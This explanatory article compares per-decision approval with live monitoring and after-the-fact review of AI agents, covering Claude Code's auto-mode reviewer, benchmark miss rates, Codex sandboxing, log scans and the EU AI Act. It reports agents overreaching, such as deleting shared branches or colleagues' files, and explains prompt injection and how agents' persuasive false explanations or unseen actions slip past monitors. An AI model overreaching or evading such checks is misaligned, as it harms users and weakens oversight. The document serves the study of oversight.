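# Human oversight of AI systems in practice: approving each decision versus monitoring systems that are already acting

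## Approving each decision, watching live and reviewing afterwards

Human oversight of AI means that at least one person supervises an AI system, usually with the authority to change what the system does or correct its effects. This definition follows *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which describes reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. Organisations rely on human oversight in fields such as medical diagnosis, hiring and driverless vehicles, and European law requires it for AI systems classed as high-risk.

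An organisation can make the system wait for a person's approval before each action, or it can let the system act and have people watch it live or read its record later. Either way, somebody has the formal power to intervene. Researchers know much less about how often that person notices a problem and stops it in time.

### What an agent does when it acts

The choice comes up constantly with AI agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent works in a loop. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* breaks this loop down into planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting, which the agent repeats until it has finished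 the task or needs a person's input.

The language model at the centre of an agent produces only text, so it cannot delete a file by itself. According to Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*, the developer gives the model a list of available operations and the inputs each one takes. To use one, the model produces a tool call, a structured request that names the operation and fills in the inputs. Ordinary software then carries out the operation and sends the result back to the model, which produces either another request or a final answer.

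Suppose a user asks an agent to clear the old files out of a shared project folder. The agent lists the folder's contents, perhaps opens a few documents, and then requests the deletion of a particular file. Before the file is deleted, the software that relays the request can hold it and show the user a permission prompt with buttons to allow or deny that one action. An approval step needs this gap between request and execution, but some tools don't give the developer one. Web search, for instance, runs on Anthropic's servers, and the developer's program usually sees the call only after the search has run.

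### One folder, three arrangements

Suppose the agent picks out 200 files, and one is the only copy of a signed contract that nobody has opened for four years.

Under per-decision authorisation, the agent needs approval before it deletes each file. The user works through 200 prompts, and the contract is kept if the user recognises it and clicks "deny". Under live monitoring, the agent deletes files without asking while the user watches their names go by. The user has a stop button, but has to become suspicious and press it before the agent reaches the contract. Under after-the-fact review, the agent finishes the job alone and the user reads the log in the evening.

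Live monitoring and after-the-fact review are both forms of post-hoc monitoring, in which the system acts without waiting for approval and people check its actions during or afterwards. "Post-hoc" is a slightly loose term for live monitoring, but even then people are reacting to something the system has already started.

Products mix these arrangements. In Anthropic's Claude apps, a user can set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". In Anthropic's example, the agent reads a calendar freely but waits for approval before it sends an invitation. A model can also act as an automated reviewer in the person's place, and it allows each proposed action, blocks it or passes it to a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that an automated reviewer would become the default in the company's coding agent for most individual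 and team subscribers, and an October update extended the change to most Claude apps. Users on those plans who want to approve each action now generally have to choose that setting.

The harm from discovering a mistake late depends on whether anyone can still undo the action. The intervention window is the time between the first sign of a problem and the moment when nobody can prevent or undo the harm any more. If deleted files go to a recycle bin that empties after thirty days, the window lasts about a month, and a user who reads the log in the evening can restore the contract. If the agent deletes files permanently, the window may last only a fraction of a second. Reading the log that evening then helps only with the next clean-up, and approval beforehand is the only one of the three arrangements that gives the user any chance to prevent the loss.

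In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents, Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. The figure is rough because Claude classified the calls using whatever context each one included. The harm from work on files varies widely. When Anthropic had a model grade harmful actions from 0 to 10, overwriting a scratch file scored 0 and deleting rows from a production database, which holds the live data a business runs on, scored 7.

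A user's instruction often leaves the scope of the task unclear. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of some code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched them against a pattern and issued a delete command, although the user may have meant only the copies on one machine. Going beyond what the user asked for or authorised in this way is called overreach. It can happen without any obvious malfunction, and the command itself looks like ordinary tidying.

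### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

Much of the literature distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves each decision, from a human "on the loop", who monitors the system and steps in when something looks wrong. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines the terms more strictly. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the process runs by default and the person can prevent, change or override the result. Baum and Laux find this boundary implicit in an older scale of automation, between level 5, where the computer acts if the human approves, and level 6, where the human has a limited time to veto.

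A version of the folder agent might announce each deletion and go ahead after ten seconds unless the user objects. On screen this looks much like a permission prompt, but it belongs with live monitoring because the agent keeps acting when the user is away. If the user leaves the room, this agent will empty the folder, whereas one that needs approval will delete nothing.

Baum and Laux also divide the on-the-loop role by timing. Their "synchronous" and "asynchronous" modes closely match live monitoring and after-the-fact review. They add an "anticipatory" mode, in which a person sets limits in advance, for example by blocking the agent's access to the contracts folder. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) applies the scheme to tutors who read transcripts of students' conversations with an AI and give feedback on its answers.

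Baum and Laux use the word "oversight" more narrowly than most people would. They reserve it for a role on the loop, because someone whose click the process needs is, in that role, a component of the process. The same person may also oversee the process, but they count that as a separate role and warn that someone who holds both can lose critical distance. Anthropic follows the common usage and treats approving actions as one method of supervising an agent. The narrower usage makes it easier to see that a person who must click "approve" for every decision, and does so without judging any of them, isn't overseeing the process even though they are fully in the loop.

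Other sources use the labels inconsistently. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, recommends "a human in the loop with the ability to deny tool invocations". Giving a person ten seconds to veto each action would satisfy that wording, but the protocol also recommends confirmation prompts. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) applies "human-in-the-loop" to systems in which the AI drives the decisions and people intervene selectively, which is nearly the opposite of approving each one. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) uses the phrase for reviewing and steering an agent throughout its work, and *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) describes both labels together as real-time oversight. Other labels include "human-in-command", in the ethics guidelines published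 by the European Commission, and "over the loop", which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses for people who set objectives and review overall performance.

The term "human in the loop" is confusing partly because of its history. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to separate traditions in aviation, where the human prevented harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorised consequential actions; and machine learning, where the human supplied training data. When a company announces that its system has a human in the loop, it is useful to find out what the system does if that human does nothing.

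### Nominal and effective control

Nominal control is a formal power to intervene, whether or not anyone can use it in practice. Effective control is the demonstrated ability to notice a problem, judge it correctly and change the outcome in time. Mitchell and colleagues write that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight.

According to Sterz and colleagues, an effective overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control (including the ability to keep paying attention), and the intention to do the job properly. They leave competence out of the definition but doubt that anyone is likely to be effective without it. They also warn that time pressure can deprive the overseer of both the knowledge and the power to act. In practice, a system's designer must therefore ensure that the overseer has the relevant information, the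 competence to interpret it, enough time, the authority to act on it, and a stop mechanism that works.

Each item can go missing from the folder example while the user remains formally in charge:

- **Information.** The prompt reads "Delete scan_0417.pdf?" and shows neither the contents nor the fact that no other copy exists. The user is free to refuse and has no reason to.
- **Competence.** The prompt shows the full command, `find . -mtime +365 -delete`. Someone used to a command line sees that it will permanently remove everything in the folder that nobody has modified for over a year. Most office workers do not.
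- **Time.** The agent deletes all 200 files in two seconds. The stop button works perfectly, and by the time the user's hand reaches it there is nothing left to stop.
- **Authority.** A trainee is watching, sees the contract's name on the list, and has instructions not to halt a clean-up without asking a manager, who is in a meeting.
- **Stop mechanism.** The button ends the agent's session, but the agent has already handed the whole list to a file server, which carries on deleting.

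In the first two cases there is even a record that a person approved the deletion. Sterz and colleagues call options of the last kind "pseudo-options", and they also apply the term to workplaces that ignore the overseer's actions by default. They hold that people are morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they had the power, knowledge and self-control to do so. By that standard, the user who approved "scan_0417.pdf" is not morally responsible for the lost contract, even if the log records the approval. They caution against using the same conditions to determine legal liability.

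After-the-fact review can have the same problem. A log that records only "clean-up complete, 200 files removed" doesn't show which files were removed, so the reviewer can't judge whether they should have been. Even a detailed log is too late if the recycle bin keeps files for 30 days and the reviewer opens the log on day 31.

Agents add a conflict of interest, because the overseer is often also the user. Mitchell and colleagues point out that users must judge the safety of each step towards a goal they want to reach. For example, someone who wants a folder emptied by lunchtime may also be responsible for protecting the files in it.

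### Lapses of attention, and how to count them

Even with all five conditions in place, people miss things, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, uses a definition from earlier research that separates errors of omission, where a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it, from errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice. The bias gets worse when the machine performs well. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are least likely to catch a mistake when the system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once and their shift is ending.

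Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person handles many similar permission requests. Anthropic describes this happening with its coding agent, where people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. A similar problem in hospitals is called alert fatigue. *Deciding with the machine* describes a nurse who, after weeks of false sepsis alarms, dismisses the next one by reflex.

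Long periods of monitoring also weaken attention, but because there is too little to do. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person's mind wanders. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats this loss of attention as the main weakness of monitoring, and rubber-stamping as the main weakness of approval. It also calls approving each action of a long-running agent "impossible by construction", which is an overstatement, since Anthropic's coding agent asked by default before running commands or modifying files until August 2026. The harder problem is getting the person to keep judging each request carefully.

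An overseer's performance can be measured by the catch rate, which is the share of dangerous or faulty actions that the overseer stops or identifies, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless actions that the overseer blocks or flags. If 10 of the 200 files should be kept, a user who refuses to delete 4 of those 10 and also refuses to delete 19 of the other 190 has a catch rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of 10%. Either rate means little alone, since a user who refuses everything catches every danger but gets no work done. Overall accuracy is even more misleading, because a user who approves all 200 deletions without reading them is right 95% of the time but has a catch rate of zero. The effect of a catch also depends on the type of oversight, since refusing a permission prompt prevents the deletion, but a user who finds it in a log may only learn that it happened.

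### Where the evidence comes from

Catch rates are hard to measure outside a laboratory, because somebody has to know which actions were dangerous. Experimenters know because they planted the dangers, but their participants usually work on artificial tasks with little of their own at stake. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) criticize most research on oversight for relying on either controlled studies of this sort or conceptual argument. They instead interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at the same company as the researchers. Such interviews can show why people check what they check and which shortcuts they take, but not how often the shortcuts fail.

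Usage records from AI companies, by contrast, cover enormous numbers of real decisions and show how often people approve, refuse or interrupt. But they seldom show which of the approved actions were harmful, so a very high approval rate could mean either that users are careless or that their agents rarely propose anything bad.

Design documents and statutes set out an overseer's formal powers, and theoretical calculations estimate how well an overseer will perform under assumptions about attention, the rarity of dangers and the time available. Official and journalistic investigations and company incident reports come closest to showing whether anyone stopped the harm in time, because they can compare the times of the first warning and the damage. But they usually start from cases in which something went wrong. An overseer who correctly refuses a deletion seldom appears in an incident report,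 so even a long series of reports cannot show what share of harmful actions overseers stop.

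## How approval and monitoring are built into AI agents

Coding agents have some of the best-documented approval systems, because their makers publish detailed guides for the programmers who configure them. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, works in a terminal or code editor, where it reads and changes files and runs shell commands, the typed instructions that operate a computer directly.

The user who asked for a clean-up of old branches got a command to delete them from a shared server. For example, `git push origin --delete old-login` deletes a branch called "old-login". Claude Code puts several checks between the model's request and the deletion, and a person takes part in only some of them.

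### From a proposed command to a permission prompt

Claude Code first compares the command with any rules the user has written. Each rule names a tool or a pattern of commands and marks it "allow", "ask" or "deny". According to Anthropic, deny rules block matching actions in every mode, while an allow rule normally lets a matching command run at once. Suppose the user allowed all commands starting with `git push` to avoid approving each upload. `git push` can also delete a branch on a server, so a deletion would run without a prompt, under a rule the user wrote weeks before anyone proposed deleting that branch.

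*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compares standing rules of this kind with approving each action and with automated review. Rules that allow or forbid an action decide the matter in advance, but an "ask" rule still requires the user to decide every time.

If no rule matches, the agent can freely take actions that change nothing, such as listing the branches. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, so the deletion waits at a permission prompt until the user allows or refuses it. In recent versions, the prompt for a shell command also has a button that approves the command and switches the session to auto mode, which ends most later prompts.

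Manual is one of six modes in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the product's guide to these settings.

| Mode | What runs without asking the user | What happens to other actions |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Manual | Reading | The user gets a permission prompt |
| Accept edits | Reading, file edits and common file commands inside the project | The user gets a permission prompt |
| Plan | Reading, and commands that an automated reviewer approves | Edits wait until the user approves a plan |
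| Auto | Reading, edits inside the project, and whatever an automated reviewer approves | The reviewer blocks them |
| Don't ask | Reading and actions approved in advance | Claude Code refuses them |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | A few actions still produce a prompt or a refusal |

Accept-edits mode suits people who would rather review changes afterwards than approve each one. Even in this mode, Claude Code asks before writing to certain protected files, including the project's version history and the agent's own settings. Anthropic tells users to use the last mode only on isolated machines where the agent cannot damage anything important.

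### Auto mode

Auto mode replaces the user's approval click with an automated reviewer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it on 24 March as a research preview, and the company opened it to all users on 10 July. It became the default on 14 August for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and Anthropic scheduled most Claude apps to follow in the last week of October. In recent versions of Claude Code, terminal and code-editor sessions on the other plans also start in auto mode, but sessions start in Manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for the US health-privacy law HIPAA.

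Anthropic justified the August change partly with an experiment in which auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than 1,053 paid testers did. The company still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business depends on.

The early steps resemble those in Manual mode. The user's rules still apply, although Claude Code suspends allow rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code. The agent can read without approval, except the first time it reads outside the project's folders. It can also make ordinary edits inside the project, because Anthropic reasons that users can check them later through version control, which records every change to the code. Most other actions, including the branch deletion in our example, go to the reviewer.

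Web pages, files and command output can contain planted instructions meant to hijack an agent, an attack known as prompt injection. A separate program on Anthropic's servers scans this material before it reaches the agent. If something looks suspicious, the program adds a warning telling the agent to distrust the text and return to the user's request. The agent still receives the text, so the protection depends on the agent following the warning.

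The reviewer, by default the model Claude Sonnet 5, judges each action in two stages. In the first, it is instructed to err on the side of blocking and gives a one-word verdict without reasoning. An action that passes runs immediately. If the reviewer flags the action, it goes over the same material again in the second stage, this time with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage runs only occasionally.

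The reviewer gets the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (except simple lookups) and a file of standing instructions for the project. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations, because an agent could produce a persuasive but false reason, such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier". It also removes the results of tool calls, so that instructions planted in a web page don't reach the reviewer.

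Anthropic also tried giving the reviewer other combinations of information. Adding the agent's explanations and the tool results made the reviewer worse at catching overreach. Showing it only the tool calls gave the lowest miss rate, but the reviewer blocked things the user had plainly requested. The chosen design also has a drawback. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. Anthropic has since restored a little context. For example, Claude Code checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it and passes the result to the reviewer.

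**Deciding whether the user agreed.** The reviewer works from a list of dangerous categories, such as destroying data permanently, sending private information outside and skipping safeguards on shared systems. It then considers exceptions and the user's intent. It starts by assuming that the user has authorised only what they asked for, not what the agent chose by itself. The reviewer should therefore block the deletion in our example, because the user never mentioned the shared server.

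Users can narrow or widen the permission in conversation. If they write "don't push", the reviewer should block every push until they lift the restriction. This is weaker than a deny rule, because Claude Code may drop the message when it condenses a long conversation. To approve a blocked action, a user has to name what makes it dangerous. For example, "you can force-push" isn't enough to let the agent overwrite a branch's history unless the user also names the branch. Anthropic designed some blocks, including those on sending code or secrets to outsiders, so that users can't lift them in conversation.

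When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the denial as the result of its tool call, with an instruction to respect the block and look for a safer route. The user gets a notification and can open a list of recently blocked actions. The session continues, so the agent usually needs only one retry after a false alarm.

After the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. Only repeated blocks trigger this pause, so a single harmful action that the reviewer wrongly allows does not bring back the prompts.

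Returning to human approval also requires someone to be available to give it. Programmers often run Claude Code from scripts, with no screen to show an approval prompt. In Anthropic's March 2026 design, reaching the limit ended such a run. In the current version, the action stays blocked and the agent keeps working without asking anyone.

In the terminal, auto mode shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown when a command would delete an especially important folder, such as the user's whole home directory. If nobody answers, Claude Code denies the command, and after three unanswered prompts it denies further such commands immediately. The folder agent in Section 1 also gave its user a countdown, but it went ahead when the time ran out. Claude Code's procedure remains per-decision authorisation even when the user is away, because the command can't run without an answer. Claude Code also denies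 an action if a technical failure leaves it without the reviewer's verdict.

### The bench test of March 2026

In March, Anthropic published its first measurements of the reviewer. It tested the reviewer on three sets of actions and found that the second stage has both benefits and drawbacks.

| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
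| 52 real overreaching actions | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms on ordinary work, but it also let through more of the dangerous actions that the first stage had flagged. The finished system caught 83% of real overreach.

The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 actions, about nine of which were missed, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also excludes overreach that nobody noticed, because it came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards.

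In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of changes proposed for the main code), the reviewer took this as permission for a force-push, which the user had never mentioned. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar action later. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

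Whether 83% is good depends on what the user was doing before. Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for someone who had turned every prompt off, but "arguably a regression" for someone who had been reading every request carefully.

### Ambiguous requests: AmPermBench

If misjudged consent is the main weakness, vague requests should expose it. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in April with AmPermBench, a set of 128 routine requests for an agent to cancel jobs, restart services, delete leftover files or clean up branches. Each request made the user's goal clear but left open which items the agent could touch or how much risk it could take.

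Claude Code took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of those that went beyond the permitted targets. This was partly because auto mode doesn't send edits to files inside the project to the reviewer, and 93 of the 253 actions were such edits. But the reviewer also missed 70.3% of the out-of-bounds actions it did review, and it blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload. They made their requests ambiguous on purpose, so 81% is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

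In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and on two competitors, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). Claude Code's automated reviewer approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. The reviewers barely distinguished out-of-scope actions from authorised ones. Claude Code's, for example, blocked 46% of the out-of-scope actions and 37% of the authorised ones, a difference that chance could explain.

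Yang and colleagues then checked whether the reviewers could have known the rules that the out-of-scope actions broke. For 132 of the 143 actions, the rule appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of ticket numbers. The benchmark's answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the user hadn't mentioned ownership. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer agreed.

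The researchers added one sentence to each request, specifying the owner, environment and component of the items the agent could change. Then they showed the reviewers the same recorded actions again.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, before and after | Authorised actions blocked, before and after |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
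| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The extra sentence also changed what the agents did. When they repeated all the tasks with the scope spelled out, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Replacing the reviewer with a stronger model brought no comparable gain. Misses did not decrease for Codex or Qwen Code, and they decreased for Claude Code only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage, which counts as a block.

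These results indicate that much of the problem lies in the request. A user facing a permission prompt may know that the colleague's files are off limits without having said so in the request. Supplying that unwritten rule is the most useful thing a human approver could do in such a case, provided the prompt shows whose files they are.

The improvement is probably a best case. The researchers took the added sentences from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, while a busy user's instructions may be incomplete or wrong. The Claude Code figures also rest on only 24 out-of-scope actions, and the reviewer missed 10, 13 and 16 of them in separate runs.

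Yang and colleagues also measured the effect of hiding tool results from the reviewer. In a separate comparison of nine models, where the scope was explicit, the reviewers missed 60% of wrongly cancelled jobs when they saw only the job's number, and 4% when they also saw the earlier lookups showing who owned the job. Anthropic withholds tool results from its reviewer to protect against planted instructions, but Yang and colleagues did not test that protection.

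### Approving a plan

The user and the agent can also agree on the scope before the work starts. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads the project, explores it with commands and writes a plan, but normally cannot edit the project's code until the user accepts the plan. The user can also edit the plan in a text editor or ask the agent to keep planning. In the branch clean-up, the user could cross the shared server out of the plan at this stage.

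The user then chooses how closely to supervise the rest. One option is to approve the plan and have the agent ask about each edit. The first option listed is to approve the plan and let the agent continue in auto mode. In auto mode, the user has judged the overall approach, but an automated reviewer judges most of the individual commands. A user who approves a plan to "remove outdated branches" hasn't yet seen which branches the agent will pick.

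Even so, one plan gives the user more to think about than a string of separate commands. Anthropic reports that users reject plans far more often than single requests. During planning, the automated reviewer usually handles exploratory commands, so the plan may be the first thing the user has to decide on.

### Codex and Amazon Bedrock

OpenAI's Codex starts from a boundary. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers. A sandbox, enforced by the operating system, limits what the agent can touch, typically to the current project folder with no network access. An approval policy then determines when the agent has to stop and ask. OpenAI lists three common policies:

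- **Untrusted:** Codex asks before any command outside a trusted set.
- **On request:** Codex works freely inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go beyond it.
- **Never:** Codex doesn't stop for approval.

Deleting the branch requires network access, so under the second policy Codex would have to ask for approval. Routine work inside the folder doesn't need approval. The user therefore gets fewer prompts, and those prompts concern actions with effects outside the sandbox. The sandbox also limits the agent when nobody is paying attention, which a permission prompt can't do.

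By default, approval requests go to the user. When OpenAI's *Auto-review* is on, a second Codex agent answers eligible requests instead, but the sandbox and approval policy stay the same. OpenAI's reasons include reviewer fatigue and lack of expertise, since users approve commands whose consequences they don't fully understand. The reviewing agent checks for risks such as leaked secrets, attempts to find passwords, and destructive actions that may be irreversible.

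Codex's reviewer gets more evidence than Claude Code's. Yang and colleagues found that it reads shortened tool results and can run its own lookups. It also rates each action on how clearly the user authorised it and how much harm it could do. In one run with the scope spelled out, it rated 76 of 84 out-of-scope actions low on authorisation. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it considered high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it considered medium-risk, nearly always remarking that the action was small, limited or reversible. A user who cares about keeping the agent within scope, and not only about preventing harm, would want those 16 blocked too.

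Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for companies that build their own agents, offers two forms of human validation. A review of how companies manage the risks of agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, "user confirmation", as simple approval of a proposed action. The second, "return of control", is for cases where a person needs to change the details or add information before the action runs. For example, if an agent proposes to book 14 days of leave for an employee who has 10, return of control lets the person correct the number instead of only answering yes or no. LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, similarly lets a person approve, edit or reject a tool call.

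To edit an action well, a person has to understand it, which takes more effort than clicking "yes". This may make it harder to approve actions without thinking, though someone who sees nothing to correct can still do so.

Bengio and colleagues also describe OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent that combined approval with monitoring. It asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences and declined some high-risk tasks. On sensitive sites such as email, it switched to a "watch mode" and continued only under the user's active supervision, whereas most live monitoring lets people watch without requiring it.

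### Stopping the agent

Once an agent is acting without asking for approval, the user's most direct control is to interrupt it. In Claude Code, a person can stop the agent partway through a task and redirect it without abandoning the work. Bengio and colleagues recommend building such controls outside the agent's reasoning, so that users can stop the agent without its cooperation.

Interrupting an agent prevents its next action but doesn't undo earlier ones. If the agent has already deleted the branch, someone has to restore it from another copy. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat reversal as a separate requirement and assign it to whoever controls the environment where the agent runs. They cite a proposal from Google Cloud to group an agent's actions so that an operator could undo each group as a unit.

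The interrupt key provides human oversight only if somebody is watching. Auto mode's notifications don't help much, because they report the actions the reviewer blocked. If the reviewer approves a harmful action, the user gets no such notice and has to spot it among all the harmless ones.

### Reviewing code before it is merged

Software teams already had a checkpoint before agents arrived, in which a colleague reads each pull request before its changes join the main code. Anthropic describes teams at Adobe and at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, that let agents work in auto mode and have engineers review the finished pull requests. At Nuro, some of the agents work overnight.

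A pull request lets a person review the agent's work after the fact, but it can also serve as per-decision authorisation of the merge if the team's settings block the code until a person approves it. The reviewer then has time to read the changes before they reach customers. A pull request shows only changes to code, so it won't show that the agent also deleted a branch on the server or sent a file somewhere during the night.

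The checkpoint is also not automatic. By default, auto mode blocks the agent from approving its own pull request or merging one that no human has approved. But it lets the agent push ordinary changes directly to the project's main branch, where there may be no pull request to review. A team that wants a person to see every change has to require it through the server's branch protection or an "ask" rule for pushes.

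An AI system may also write the review. With OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*, Codex reads the proposed changes and posts a standard review on GitHub, where many teams keep their code. OpenAI presents this as an additional review. It has the same format as a colleague's comments, so a team that counts reviews also needs to check who wrote them.

### Scanning the logs

The last layer is the record of what the agent did. Codex can export its users' requests, the approval decisions, the results of tool calls and the network connections it allowed or refused. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company uses these logs in its own security work. When security software on an employee's computer raises an alert about unusual Codex activity, an AI triage agent goes through the logs to work out what the user wanted and what the agent did.

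Anthropic has a similar arrangement for sessions from users who let the company analyse their data. An automated safety pipeline flags some sessions, and in a study of sessions from May and June 2026 a model graded the flagged ones for harm. Scans like these let a small team cover far more sessions than it could read, but people usually see only the sessions the software picks out. They can't judge a session that the first filter misses, and they may not see a flagged one until long after the action. Later incident reports include cases that log scans found only after such a delay.

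Anyone interpreting the record also needs to know who or what made each decision. An approval in a Codex log may have come from the user or from the reviewing agent. In Claude Code, an organisation can install a program that answers certain permission prompts, so an answer to a prompt doesn't prove that a person read it.

The confusion can even affect the automated reviewer. An agent working on a large task may delegate parts of it to other agents, called subagents. A subagent receives the first agent's instructions where a user's message would normally be, so everything they ask for looks as if a person had authorised it. Anthropic therefore has the reviewer check the assignment before the subagent starts, while the reviewer can still compare it with what the user said. The reviewer checks again when the subagent finishes, after the actions have already happened. If it finds a problem, Claude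 Code adds a warning to the subagent's report before delivering it to the agent that assigned the work.

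## What the law asks of a human overseer

Developers can usually choose between permission prompts, an automated reviewer and a log that somebody reads later, but the law limits that choice for some uses of AI. The two main European laws are the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts automated decisions about people. Neither has much bearing on the actions that a coding agent typically needs approval for. Deleting a branch isn't a decision about a person, and tidying up code isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses.

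Hiring is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Suppose an employer uses an AI system to score 400 job applicants, and it marks 300 for rejection. The AI Act requires that people be able to oversee the system. Under the GDPR, it matters whether a person or the software rejected each applicant.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them "effectively" during use, in order to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A provider is a company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. It can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. These measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, but the article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

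The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things that the provider must enable an overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

The first is to understand what the system can and can't do, and to monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions. A recruiter might need to know that the system scores people with career breaks unreliably. The recruiter should also be able to notice if it suddenly starts rejecting everyone from one university.

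The second is to remain aware of automation bias. This clause unusually writes a psychological finding into law, but it requires only awareness. A recruiter can know about automation bias and still accept the 300th suggested rejection without opening the CV. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the clause, calls its requirements unclear.

The third is to interpret the output correctly. If an applicant scores 62, the recruiter has to know whether that is a predicted chance of success, a rank or a measure of similarity to people the company hired before.

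The fourth is to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. This comes closest to an approval step, but the overseer only needs the power to refuse, and the system doesn't have to wait for anyone to use that power. The word "reverse" also covers outputs that have already taken effect, so a button that reinstates a rejected applicant could count.

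The fifth is to intervene or to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar means that halts it "in a safe state". The safe-state requirement matters for AI agents because a stop button that leaves a file server still deleting, as in the folder example, would be hard to reconcile with it.

The Act's explanatory text on oversight, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, adds that some systems should have built-in constraints they cannot override. The sandbox around OpenAI's Codex works on this principle.

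Article 14 therefore doesn't generally require a person to authorise each decision. An employer could let the system send out rejections by itself and still satisfy these five points, provided a recruiter understood the system and could override and stop it. Live monitoring can meet the requirement, and reviewing decisions afterwards can be part of meeting it.

**The two-person rule.** Remote biometric identification is the exception, because it requires per-decision authorisation. These systems identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a railway station with photographs of wanted people. The deployer may not act or make any decision based on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

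Most of the protection comes from requiring the two people to verify the match separately. If each person wrongly confirms one false match in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly confirm one in a hundred. If the second person copies the first, the rate stays at one in ten. Under Recital 73, it could be enough for the system's logs to record the two verifications automatically. Such a log shows that two people confirmed the match, but not whether the second person looked at the faces.

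The rule also doesn't apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. It may therefore not cover some of the most serious consequences of a false match, such as a wrongful arrest.

### The deployer's duty and the new dates

A provider can supply a good override button, but it can't ensure that the customer assigns a suitable person to use it. Article 26 therefore requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. A trainee who needs a manager's permission to stop a clean-up would lack the authority Article 26 requires. Deployers must also monitor the system's operation and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

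The article doesn't mention time explicitly. An employer could give one well-trained recruiter full authority over all 300 rejections but only an afternoon to review them. Whether this breaches the duty depends on how regulators and courts interpret "support" and "effectively".

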